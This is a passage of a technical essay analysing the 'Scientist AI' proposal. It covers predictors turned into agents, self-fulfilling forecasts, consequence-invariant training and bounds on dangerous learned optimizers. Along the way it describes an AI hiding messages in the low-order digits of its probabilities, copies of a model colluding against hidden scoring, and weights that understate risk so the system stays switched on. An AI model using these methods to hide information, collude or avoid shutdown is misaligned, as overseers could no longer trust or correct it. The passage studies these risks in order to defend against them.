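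These methods also assume that the planner has an accurate model of the world. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, devised a simple problem to show what happens without one. Of 100 actions, the first always gives a reward of 1, and 98 others always give 0.99. The last is equally likely to give 2 every time or −2 every time, so it has a 50 per cent chance of being the best action, and a single try would show whether it is. But its expected reward is 0, so a planner that weights actions by $e^{\text{expected reward}}$ chooses it only 0.37 per cent of the time. Over ten rounds, trying it once and then sticking with the best action gives an average total reward of 13.5, compared with 10 for always taking the first.

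O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the "posterior" in this framework generally bears little relation to the agent's real probability that an action is best. An ordinary posterior depends on observed evidence, but the key evidence here is a success that nobody has observed.

### Asking for a plan

Users of an inference system will often want plans, and Bengio and colleagues admitted in 2025 that this weakens their case for the Scientist AI. They wrote that sampling high-probability plans "might mimic reward maximization" even without a formal reward. They also worried that a goal that is hard to reach safely could push the system towards loopholes in its safety rules.

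The second problem can arise even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose managers respond to a fault by repairing it 99 per cent of the time and by falsifying the inspection record 1 per cent of the time. For an ordinary fault, a repair keeps the line open half the time and a false record does so 95 per cent of the time. Given that the line stays open, the probability that the managers falsified the record is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.495), or about 2 per cent. If the fault is so serious that a repair keeps the line open only once in 1,000 attempts, while a false record still does so half the time, that probability rises to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83 per cent. Conditioning on a difficult goal can therefore make a dishonest plan likely even though managers rarely falsify records.

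In the second case, the premise that the line stays open had a probability of 0.6 per cent. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail, a second copy of the system that checks questions and answers, which could reject queries with very improbable premises. It would also block plans whose estimated probability of causing harm is too high. With a threshold of 1 per cent for premises, the guardrail would stop the falsified record, but it would also block requests for honest solutions to hard problems.

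Users can also add search from outside by asking for the success probability of many plans and choosing the highest. This favors plans whose chances the network overestimates. If 1,000 plans all have a true success probability of 0.5, and the network's estimates are off by about 0.1 in random directions, the highest estimate will typically be about 0.8. Bengio and colleagues call such finds "false treasures", which exist in the model but not in reality. They hope that averaging over many theories will avoid them.

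An objective supplied by a query can still be pursued after the query has been answered. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of asking how to cure cancer and getting a series of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it. The person who asked supplied the objective, which covered patients everywhere, and the inference system stopped using that objective once it had answered. An agent that people built on the system's advice might keep pursuing it.

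### When a classifier becomes a player

Someone who wants more than one plan can write software that queries the network repeatedly. In the factory, the software might query it every hour for the action that would make the line most likely to be running in a month, carry out that action, and add the new sensor readings to the next query. The network would process each query independently, but the software would store the objective and a record of what had happened. In Demski's terms, each answer may come from selection, while the loop as a whole is a control process.

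Bengio and colleagues recognise that users could turn the Scientist AI into an agent in this way, deliberately or by accident. Their defence is again the guardrail, which they say must be at least as capable as the system it checks. They add that technical measures alone won't be enough and that laws and treaties will also be needed. In such an agent, whoever writes the software supplies the objective, which lasts until someone switches the loop off.

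In the forum discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, one commenter thought that the ease of turning a predictor into an agent undermines the distinction between the two. The paper contrasts a chess program with a classifier, but the commenter replied that it would be easy to train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. Such a classifier becomes a player as soon as someone labels its outputs "moves", without any change inside it. Similarly, describing a language model as merely predicting the next word reveals very little about how dangerous it is.

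The best reply in the discussion came from a participant who distinguished their own view from Bengio's. The participant argued that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent them. If people change how they respond, such an agent has to change its outputs to cause the same outcome, as the factory program would to cause a shutdown, while a system that selects answers by a criterion such as truth does not.

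To apply this test to the chess classifier, suppose it gives one move a 70 per cent chance of winning and another a 20 per cent chance, and the software around it plays the highest-rated move. If someone changes the software to play the lowest-rated move, the classifier's ratings stay the same, but the combined program now tries to lose. A system that was itself trying to win, and knew about the change, would swap the two ratings. The goal of winning therefore lies in the question the classifier answers and the rule that turns ratings into moves, and changing either one removes the goal.

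This reply successfully defends the classifier, but the original objection still holds for the combined program, which plays to win and may play very well. The commenter added that such combinations are easy to make by accident, so avoiding building an agent may be harder than choosing to build one. If a company asks a truthful system which code to put in a robot and always installs the answer, the system's outputs reliably affect the world, even without a feedback loop. The participant who had defended the distinction agreed that a loop with feedback could produce dangerous agency, but found a single request for a plan much less worrying.

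They also disagreed about training. The defender expected training to produce agents more readily when it rewards outcomes, when those outcomes take longer to arrive and when the system interacts closely with the world. A system trained for years on a company's share price would be at one extreme, and one trained only on the accuracy of its outputs would be at the other. By this standard, it matters where the chess classifier's labels come from. If they come from the results of games in which the software plays its recommendations, rather than from a fixed set of expert ratings, training depends on what the classifier's own moves lead to, and the boundary between classifier and player is much less clear. Another comment added that the less agentic method might need more computing power to reach the same level of ability, and that the extra power might make agency more likely.

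### Choosing the next calculation

A system with limited computing time has to choose which calculations to do, even when nobody has asked it for a plan, because it can't do every relevant one. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of such choices around 1990. In their theory, the value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the final result, minus the loss from the time it takes.

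Suppose the factory program roughly estimates a 0.60 probability that the machine will fail, and can do one more calculation before reporting. A detailed simulation is equally likely to move the estimate to 0.9 or 0.3, and a quick check is equally likely to move it to 0.65 or 0.55. The expected logarithmic penalty is 0.673 if the program stops now, 0.468 after the simulation, and 0.668 after the check. If the simulation takes ten seconds, the check takes one, and each second adds 0.01 to the penalty, then the simulation has a net value of about 0.105 and the check a net value of −0.005. So the program should run the simulation and skip the check.

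This is goal-like behaviour, since the program compares possible steps and takes the one with the highest score. A network that learned to choose steps this way internally would meet the 2019 definition of an optimizer. But the program's objective covers only the expected error of one answer and the time spent on it. The designers supply this objective when they set the penalties for error and for each second of computing, and it no longer applies once the program reports its answer.

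Russell and Wefald were mainly interested in agents that have to act, and they valued a computation by the action it helps to choose. Suppose that shutting the line costs $40,000 and a breakdown costs $100,000. At a breakdown probability of 0.60, running the machine has an expected cost of $60,000, so the managers should shut the line. The quick check is now worth nothing, because they would shut the line whether it gave 0.65 or 0.55. The simulation is worth $5,000, before accounting for its running time, because at 0.3 they would keep the line open, at an expected cost of $30,000. Here the choice of calculation does depend on consequences for the factory, and the objective includes more than the answer, because the designers have scored calculations by what the managers will do with the result.

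The Scientist AI's search for explanations that make it less uncertain about a hard question stays within the query. But its uncertainty must be measured carefully, because a score that rewarded confidence alone would favour explanations that make it overconfident. If the correct probability is 0.60, for example, an explanation that moves the answer to 0.99 makes the AI look much more certain but raises the average penalty from 0.67 to 1.85.

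The list of permitted steps also matters. A program that can only do more arithmetic within a fixed time limit can't improve its score by obtaining more hardware. If its options include renting a server or emailing an expert, improving the same score can lead it to act on the world.

Working out the value of every possible calculation would also take time. Russell and Wefald therefore looked only one calculation ahead, which takes little time but can miss useful combinations. Suppose a machine fails only when exactly one of two valves is open, and each valve is equally likely to be open or shut. Working out the state of one valve leaves the probability of failure at 0.5, so that step seems worthless, even though working out both would show whether the machine will fail. Nicholas Hay, Russell and colleagues gave the theory a firmer statistical basis in 2012. They found a case in which even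 the best possible policy isn't certain to stop calculating and reach a decision. Designers who want the objective to end with the query therefore need a firm deadline.

### Choosing an experiment

Some questions need new evidence, and then the system's choices affect more than its own calculations. Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to suggest experiments according to their expected information gain, which is how much the result is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. There are too many possible experiments to list, so they would train one network to estimate the gain and another to propose more informative experiments more often. To simulate training examples, the system would draw a candidate experiment, then a theory from its posterior, and then a result that the theory predicts.

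The three theories of the vibrating machine had posterior probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and only the second and third predict a failure this week. One experiment is to let the machine run and see whether it fails. Since each theory makes a definite prediction, the expected information gain is the uncertainty of a 60:40 event, or 0.971 bits. Another experiment is to remove the bearing and inspect it. If only the second theory implies a worn bearing, the expected gain is that of a 35:65 event, or 0.934 bits. Letting the machine run therefore scores slightly higher, even though it has a 60 per cent chance of wrecking the machine, because the score doesn't include the cost of replacing it.

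A system that generates experiments is goal-directed in a limited sense. It chooses an action for the observation it will produce, but scores the resulting state of its own knowledge. The designers supply the objective by choosing information gain, and the scientists supply the theories to which it applies. If the system plans only one experiment, the objective ends when the result comes in. If it planned a long series of experiments together, it would have reason to favour early steps that made later ones more informative, such as acquiring better instruments.

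Bengio and colleagues propose that people carry out or simulate the experiments after a guardrail removes dangerous and unethical ones. They also foresee that a system might tamper with its sources of information. To prevent this, they would exclude tampering from the permitted experiments and treat the system's own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that good science needs an agent, because observations alone can't distinguish a cause from an effect or a shared cause without further assumptions. A system that never acts would therefore fall behind rivals that do. A reader answered that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects, and that people are usually right when they call something a cause. The objector thought this would produce an index of existing knowledge rather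 than a scientist. But the proposal does include experiments. The system suggests them and people decide whether to do them, which may be slower but doesn't rule out learning about causes.

In the discussion of the 2025 paper, another commenter argued that the system is an agent if anyone plans to do the experiments it suggests. The reply was that developers wouldn't train it on the outcomes of its suggestions. The results would still enter its data, because Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle in which each experiment adds observations and the system updates its theories. But the results wouldn't be used to reward the generator for choosing that experiment, since it learns from simulated gains. If developers instead rewarded the generator for how much each real experiment reduced uncertainty, training would favour anything in the laboratory that raised that number, including interference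 with the instruments.

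## What would give an inference system aims beyond its query

Rewarding a system for the results of its experiments in a real laboratory would train it to interfere with that laboratory. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety argument depends on excluding every such training signal. But an inference system could still influence the world in ways nobody asked for. A forecast can bring about what it predicts, a network uses the same weights for every answer, and a hypothesis can contain an agent with its own plans.

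### Training on consequences

A training process is consequence-invariant if no signal in it depends on the effects of deploying the network's predictions. Bengio and colleagues apply this condition to the training objective, the weight updates, and the choice among checkpoints, the copies of the network saved during training. None of these may favour a network because of what its answers have caused or might cause.

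Bengio and colleagues allow developers to compare checkpoints only on fixed records, a rule that is easy to break by accident. Suppose a factory's managers read a daily forecast of whether the production line will stop. On doubtful days, checkpoint A gives a probability of 0.5, the managers carry on as usual, and the line stops half the time. Checkpoint B gives 0.99, and the alarmed managers stop the line on 99 doubtful days in 100. A's average logarithmic penalty is 0.69 and B's is 0.06. Developers who try out both and keep the more accurate one will choose B, although B is accurate only because its forecasts lead the managers to stop the line. Last year, before either checkpoint existed, the line stopped on half the doubtful days. On those records, A's penalty would still be 0.69, but B's would be 2.31.

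*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on forecasts that influence events, describes performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on data that deploying the model has changed. B has the lower performative risk, so a process that minimised it would favour stopping the line even if no developer wanted that.

A consequence-invariant process can still teach a network to forecast the effects of its own answers. Developers can ask what the managers would do if they read a forecast of 0.99 and penalise the network for predicting their response incorrectly, but the process does not allow them to penalise it because the line would stop.

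The rule also lets developers record what the network's answers caused and train a later network on those records, which has its own risks. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports earlier findings that when people rely too heavily on a model's predictions, retraining it on the resulting data increases its false alarms. In the factory, the stops that B caused would look like evidence that doubtful days are dangerous, unless the records also showed which forecast the managers had read.

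Selection between models also happens outside the training code. If a company withdraws one version after a bad month and trains a replacement, the first version's consequences have helped determine which network people use. Bengio and colleagues rule this out as well, but it is hard to see how a company could sell a predictor for years without ever doing it.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

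LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* points out that a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose can make his prediction come true by playing badly. A system that only makes predictions can similarly affect the outcome if people act on its predictions.

Suppose the line stops only if at least two of three managers vote to stop it, and each manager independently votes to stop with a probability equal to the forecast $p$. The true probability of a stop is then

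$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

A forecast of 0.6 would be wrong, because it would raise the true probability to 0.648. But 0, 0.5 and 1 are fixed points, meaning that each is exactly right once the managers have read it. Accuracy doesn't determine which of the three to report, but the choice affects whether the factory runs.

Retraining on the latest results wouldn't be a neutral way to settle the matter. If the first forecast was 0.6 and each new one matched the results of the last, the forecasts would rise to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.90, and then towards 1. From 0.4 they would fall towards 0. A small error that put the first forecast above or below 0.5 would therefore determine what happened to the line.

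A network that chose its forecasts by their expected score would avoid 0.5, because the average penalty is 0.69 there and zero at 0 and 1. Since 0 and 1 score equally well, even a very slight preference about the factory could determine which one the network chose.

Such a network might not report a fixed point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every scoring rule that normally rewards honesty has cases where a dishonest forecast scores best. For example, suppose a forecast of $p$ makes the true probability $0.2 + 0.6p$. The only fixed point is 0.5, with a penalty of 0.693. Announcing 0.8 makes the true probability 0.68 and lowers the penalty to 0.667, because the outcome becomes easier to predict, which more than offsets the exaggeration. In the paper's simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10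 per cent were common.

Consequence-invariant training never rewards a network for choosing forecasts in this way, but the network might do it anyway. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests that a network could learn to search for high-scoring predictions on historical data, which its answers can't affect, and then run the same search after deployment, when its answers can affect what happens. Such a network would be a learned optimizer with accuracy as its objective. The paper proposes having predictors compete in a zero-sum game, so that a predictor gains no advantage from making the world more predictable if its rival can predict the new outcome equally well.

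### Who chooses the forecast

Bengio and colleagues would take the choice of forecast away from the network. They would ask how likely the line is to stop if the managers read a forecast of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, rather than just how likely it is to stop. With the three voting managers, the correct answers are 0.104, 0.5 and 0.972. Each question has only one correct answer, so accuracy is enough to determine it.

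Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such counterfactual questions is an open problem. The managers read only one forecast each day, so nobody observes what they would have done after reading another.

A simpler counterfactual question is how likely the line is to stop if nobody ever learns the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this assumes a situation that won't occur, since whoever asked the question is about to read the answer.

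Even with perfect counterfactual answers, something has to choose which forecast the managers see. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the software around the network, which must follow written rules that people can audit. One acceptable rule is to release the self-consistent forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If a sudden stop could injure someone, the software would release the forecast of 0. This rule is openly goal-directed, but people can read and change it, which they can't easily do with a preference in a network's weights.

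Heitzig thinks choosing among self-consistent answers is a form of agency, and he proposes to remove the choice by reporting a range. One end is the event's probability if the system declined to answer. The other is the value the forecasts would settle on if the system kept correcting itself. Suppose managers who received no forecast would stop the line with probability 0.4. Announcing 0.4 would make the true probability 0.352, announcing 0.352 would make it 0.284, and so on down to zero. The system would therefore report "0 to 0.4". The method assumes that a range never provokes a stronger reaction than the numbers inside it would.

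This removes the choice, but the system must still estimate the starting point. If the managers' unprompted probability of stopping the line were 0.6, the range would be "0.6 to 1", so when that probability is near 0.5, a small error in the estimate could reverse the advice. Heitzig offers a wider range that always includes every fixed point, but in the factory it would run from 0 to 1 and be of no use to the managers.

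### What symmetry in training can guarantee

Some situations have a continuum of self-consistent forecasts. Bengio and colleagues imagine a number that goes up or down by one at every step. If a predictor forecasts any probability between 0.25 and 0.75 that the number will go up, that becomes the true probability. The predictor could steer the number to 5 by forecasting 0.75 whenever it was below 5 and 0.25 whenever it was above. Checking the predictor's accuracy would not reveal the steering, because all its forecasts would be correct.

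They use the example to explain a formal version of consequence invariance. Let $\sigma$ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping every upward step with a downward one. Write $T(Q \to Q')$ for the probability that an update turns network $Q$ into network $Q'$. Consequence-invariant training then requires

$$T(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = T(Q \to Q').$$

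Training must be as likely to turn one mirrored network into another as it is to make the same change to the originals.

If the finished network also had this symmetry, it couldn't steer towards 5. A network that forecasts 0.75 when the number is at 3 would have to forecast 0.25 at −3, and that forecast would push the number further from 5. The network could still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

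However, training that favours neither 5 nor −5 might still produce a network that steers towards 5, just as a fair coin favours neither side but always lands on one. Bengio and colleagues impose consequence invariance only on the training process because a real network will make lopsided errors throughout its training. The condition therefore removes the pressure towards any particular aim, but they need a separate argument to show that training is unlikely to produce one by accident.

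### One aim in thousands of separate answers

A plan that unfolds over months seems to require memory. Bengio and colleagues make their network stateless, so each answer depends only on the current query. If the network gave a manager a misleading answer on Monday, it would have no record of that answer on Tuesday.

But the weights are the same for every query. Suppose they contain a rule to report a low risk whenever a question concerns keeping the system switched on. That rule would affect every such answer in the same way. A more flexible rule could have the network work out each time which answer would best keep the system running. Neither rule would require memory or communication between runs.

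Queries can also reintroduce memory. Bengio and colleagues allow a query about possible harm to include a history of earlier queries, which the network may well need to recognise a gradual danger. The answers can carry extra information too. If the network reports a probability to 20 binary digits, it could hide a ten-bit message in the last ten while changing the value by less than 0.001. Rounding answers to two decimal places would leave much less room for messages.

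Raymond D, who used the chess classifier to criticise the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, thinks that counterfactual queries fail if different copies of a system collude. Suppose developers hide one copy's forecast and score it later, while people read and act on another copy's answers. The second copy could then give answers that lead people to make the hidden forecast come true. The two copies would need to share an aim, which identical weights could give them. Consequence-invariant training wouldn't reward this collusion, because it never scores a copy on events after deployment. But it couldn't prevent the collusion if the network had acquired the aim in some other way.

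Raymond D also argues that a mismatch between a system's world model and reality could produce something equivalent to a persistent goal, even if the system had no hidden goals and all its predictions were accurate. For example, a network might attribute a fault to worn belts when the bearings are the cause, if both explanations predict the same sensor readings. Its answers would then steer every factory towards replacing belts. This could do real damage, but the network wouldn't adapt its answers to keep factories replacing belts. If managers started to ignore its warnings, it would go on reporting the same probabilities, whereas a network that aimed to get belts replaced would have to make its warnings more alarming.

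In principle, averaging over all the explanations that fit the data would also prevent a network from settling on belts. But a network can only approximate that average, and Raymond D doubts that people could tell whether a superintelligent system was exploiting its freedom to choose between explanations.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

Even a network that computed the posterior perfectly might give answers that serve someone's aims. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described this problem in 2016 for an idealised reasoner that treats every computer program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs higher priors. Some short programs simulate a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves. Its inhabitants might work out that somebody is using programs like the one simulating them to make predictions. They could then make their universe produce accurate predictions until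 an important decision came up, and then produce a false one. Until then, the program would fit the evidence as well as a hypothesis that nobody was manipulating.

Suppose an honest theory assigns a disaster probability 0.9, the inhabited program assigns it zero, and both fit all the data so far. If the inhabited program is ten bits longer, its posterior probability is about 0.001 and the reasoner reports 0.899. If it is ten bits shorter, the reasoner reports less than 0.001. In both cases the reasoner only applies Bayes' rule. The inhabitants do all the planning, so they can manipulate the answer even if the inference procedure doesn't search for outcomes.

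Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can describe a malicious agent without being one, and that people could discover an explanation involving such an agent by asking the network how it accounts for its data. They also argue that a posterior that gave significant probability to a malicious agent would predict the harm the agent was going to cause, so the system would become more cautious.

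This is a good reply if the agent is a saboteur in the factory. It is weaker against Christiano's inhabitants, who act through the prediction itself and would make their program predict no harm. Bengio and colleagues also require hypotheses to explain future events by mechanisms that already explain past ones. This requirement excludes a theory whose laws change on the day of deployment, but it may not exclude an agent that waits for the right circumstances to act, because a single mechanism can behave differently in different circumstances.

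They expect mechanisms capable of sustaining a difficult harmful plan to make up very little of a neutral prior, but nobody knows how to check this for all short programs. The extreme version is less worrying in practice because a real network wouldn't have enough compute to simulate a universe. A hypothesis that requires much less compute, such as that someone has arranged the training records to mislead their reader, raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

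### The bound on dangerous predictors

To prove anything about the risk of a dangerous predictor, Bengio and colleagues first define one. The designers specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human control. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the event's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the event's probability. If the increase reaches a set limit, the system withholds the answer. A predictor is dangerous if, even with this guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen threshold, compared with never answering. The probabilities in that comparison come from the exact posterior.

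The theorem then states that at every step of training,

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band of similar training loss when the weights are random, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how many times larger training can make the share in any band. The following numbers are invented:

| | Low-loss band | High-loss band |
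|---|---|---|
| Dangerous share with random weights | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| Factor by which training raises it | 200 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous share after training | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 10 million |

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, so the bound is one in a million. The proof is essentially that the trained share can't exceed this bound in either band, so it can't exceed it overall, however training divides the networks between the bands.

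It is difficult to show that the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues assume that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss and that training doesn't greatly increase their share. The proof doesn't use consequence invariance, which is only a reason to expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be modest. If the initial share were one in a billion and training produced a dangerous network half the time, $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be at least 500 million. The theorem would still be true, but its bound would be at least one half.

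The safety argument also assumes that the posterior is adequate, meaning that a system giving exactly the posterior's answers would stay below the harm threshold. The guardrail doesn't ensure this, because it checks answers one at a time. Suppose it blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.02 or more, and the system releases 1,000 answers that each raise them by 0.01. If these effects add up, the total increase is 10, which turns a one-in-a-million chance of harm into a chance of about 2 per cent. The posterior might also assign too low a probability to a danger because the data contain too little information about it. The theorem wouldn't classify a predictor as dangerous because of that danger.

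If the posterior is adequate, a simpler result holds without any claim about rarity. With enough computation, the network's answers approach the posterior's, so the system approaches safety. The bound is meant to cover networks that fall short of that limit, as every real network will. LawZero's announcement of the work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee.

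### Rarity and the learned optimizer

Fornasiere and colleagues give an informal version of the rarity argument. A persistent goal in a complex world requires many coordinated choices, so a network with random weights is very unlikely to have one. This is true, but such a network is also very unlikely to predict anything well, and training routinely produces good predictors.

The formal version avoids this problem by comparing networks with similar losses. Suppose one random network in $10^{3000}$ predicts well enough to reach the lowest band. If one in $10^{3010}$ reaches it and is dangerous, the dangerous share of the band is one in ten billion. If one in $10^{3001}$ reaches it and is dangerous, the share is one in ten. In both cases, dangerous networks of this quality are extremely rare among all random networks, so we can infer almost nothing from that rarity. We need to know how common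 they are among networks that predict equally well.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate their case with a mental health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users, a guardrail might have to misjudge 100 conversational turns per user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in $10^{20000}$ would make all of them. They add that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

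It would be a bad mistake to assume that a learned optimizer's errors are independent, because one short routine with the wrong objective could produce all 10,000 of them. If specifying that routine took fifty bits, roughly one network in $10^{15}$ would have it, which is rare but far more common than one in $10^{20000}$.

Such a network could also have a very low loss. If it answers perfectly except on one query in 100,000, where it reports a 0.01 probability of harm instead of the correct 0.5, its average loss rises by only 0.000016. Bengio and colleagues require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, which would increase the loss from such errors. This helps most if the training questions include the situations in which the network would mislead people.

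Training might make learned optimizers more common simply because they are useful. If a search routine helps a network answer hard queries, training will select it for its accuracy, and any objective the routine has acquired could spread with it. This wouldn't violate consequence invariance. Some evidence suggests that training can select general methods even when their loss is slightly higher, since the transformers that Raventós and colleagues studied moved from using a list of tasks to general regression. But that general method had no aims in the world, so the experiment is not evidence that training makes harmful objectives more common.

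Bengio and colleagues answer that the origin of the errors doesn't matter, because an inner optimizer would have to make the same rare pattern of mistakes as any other dangerous network. But they are counting patterns of answers, while the objection is about how many settings of the weights produce each pattern. To answer the objection, they would also need to show that harmful patterns don't come from unusually simple or common algorithms.

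They have a refined version of the theorem that makes this dependence explicit. Within a band $B$, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most

$$\exp\left[K_B + K_B^{\mu} + \ln N_H - d_B\Psi_B\right].$$

The last term measures how sparse harmful patterns are, and the others weaken the bound. $K_B$ accounts for enrichment by training, $K_B^{\mu}$ accounts for any bias in the starting weights, and $N_H$ is the number of different harmful patterns. With invented values of 20, 5 and 50 for the first three terms and 700 for the last, the bound is about $10^{-271}$. If a simple routine makes harmful patterns so common that the last term drops to 60, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

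Bengio and colleagues leave open the concern that an inner optimizer might hide its aim behind coherent explanations. The system is meant to express its reasoning in statements people can inspect, but some of what a network represents may never appear in words. They maintain that such an optimizer would have to either reveal itself in its explanations or keep making errors of a kind they consider rare, so their argument again depends on the disputed assumption.

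Experiments could more easily refute that assumption than confirm it. Bengio and colleagues suggest training networks from many random starting points, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ isn't small. But if a search of 3,000 networks found none, researchers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the share is below about one in a thousand. Lowering that bound to one in a billion would take about three billion networks. Researchers could also test whether features that influence training, such as the size of the gradients, predict which networks are dangerous. If these features do, $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be large.

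Since nobody can measure such small probabilities directly, other safeguards matter. *AI Safety* (2026) supports using the Scientist AI's predictor to assess risks but recommends adding partly independent controls. In the design that Bengio and colleagues analyse, the guardrail relies on the same network it checks. If two checks each miss 1 per cent of dangerous answers and their failures are independent, both miss only one in 10,000. If the same flaw in the weights causes both failures, the second check catches nothing that the first missed, and the combined miss rate stays at one in 100.
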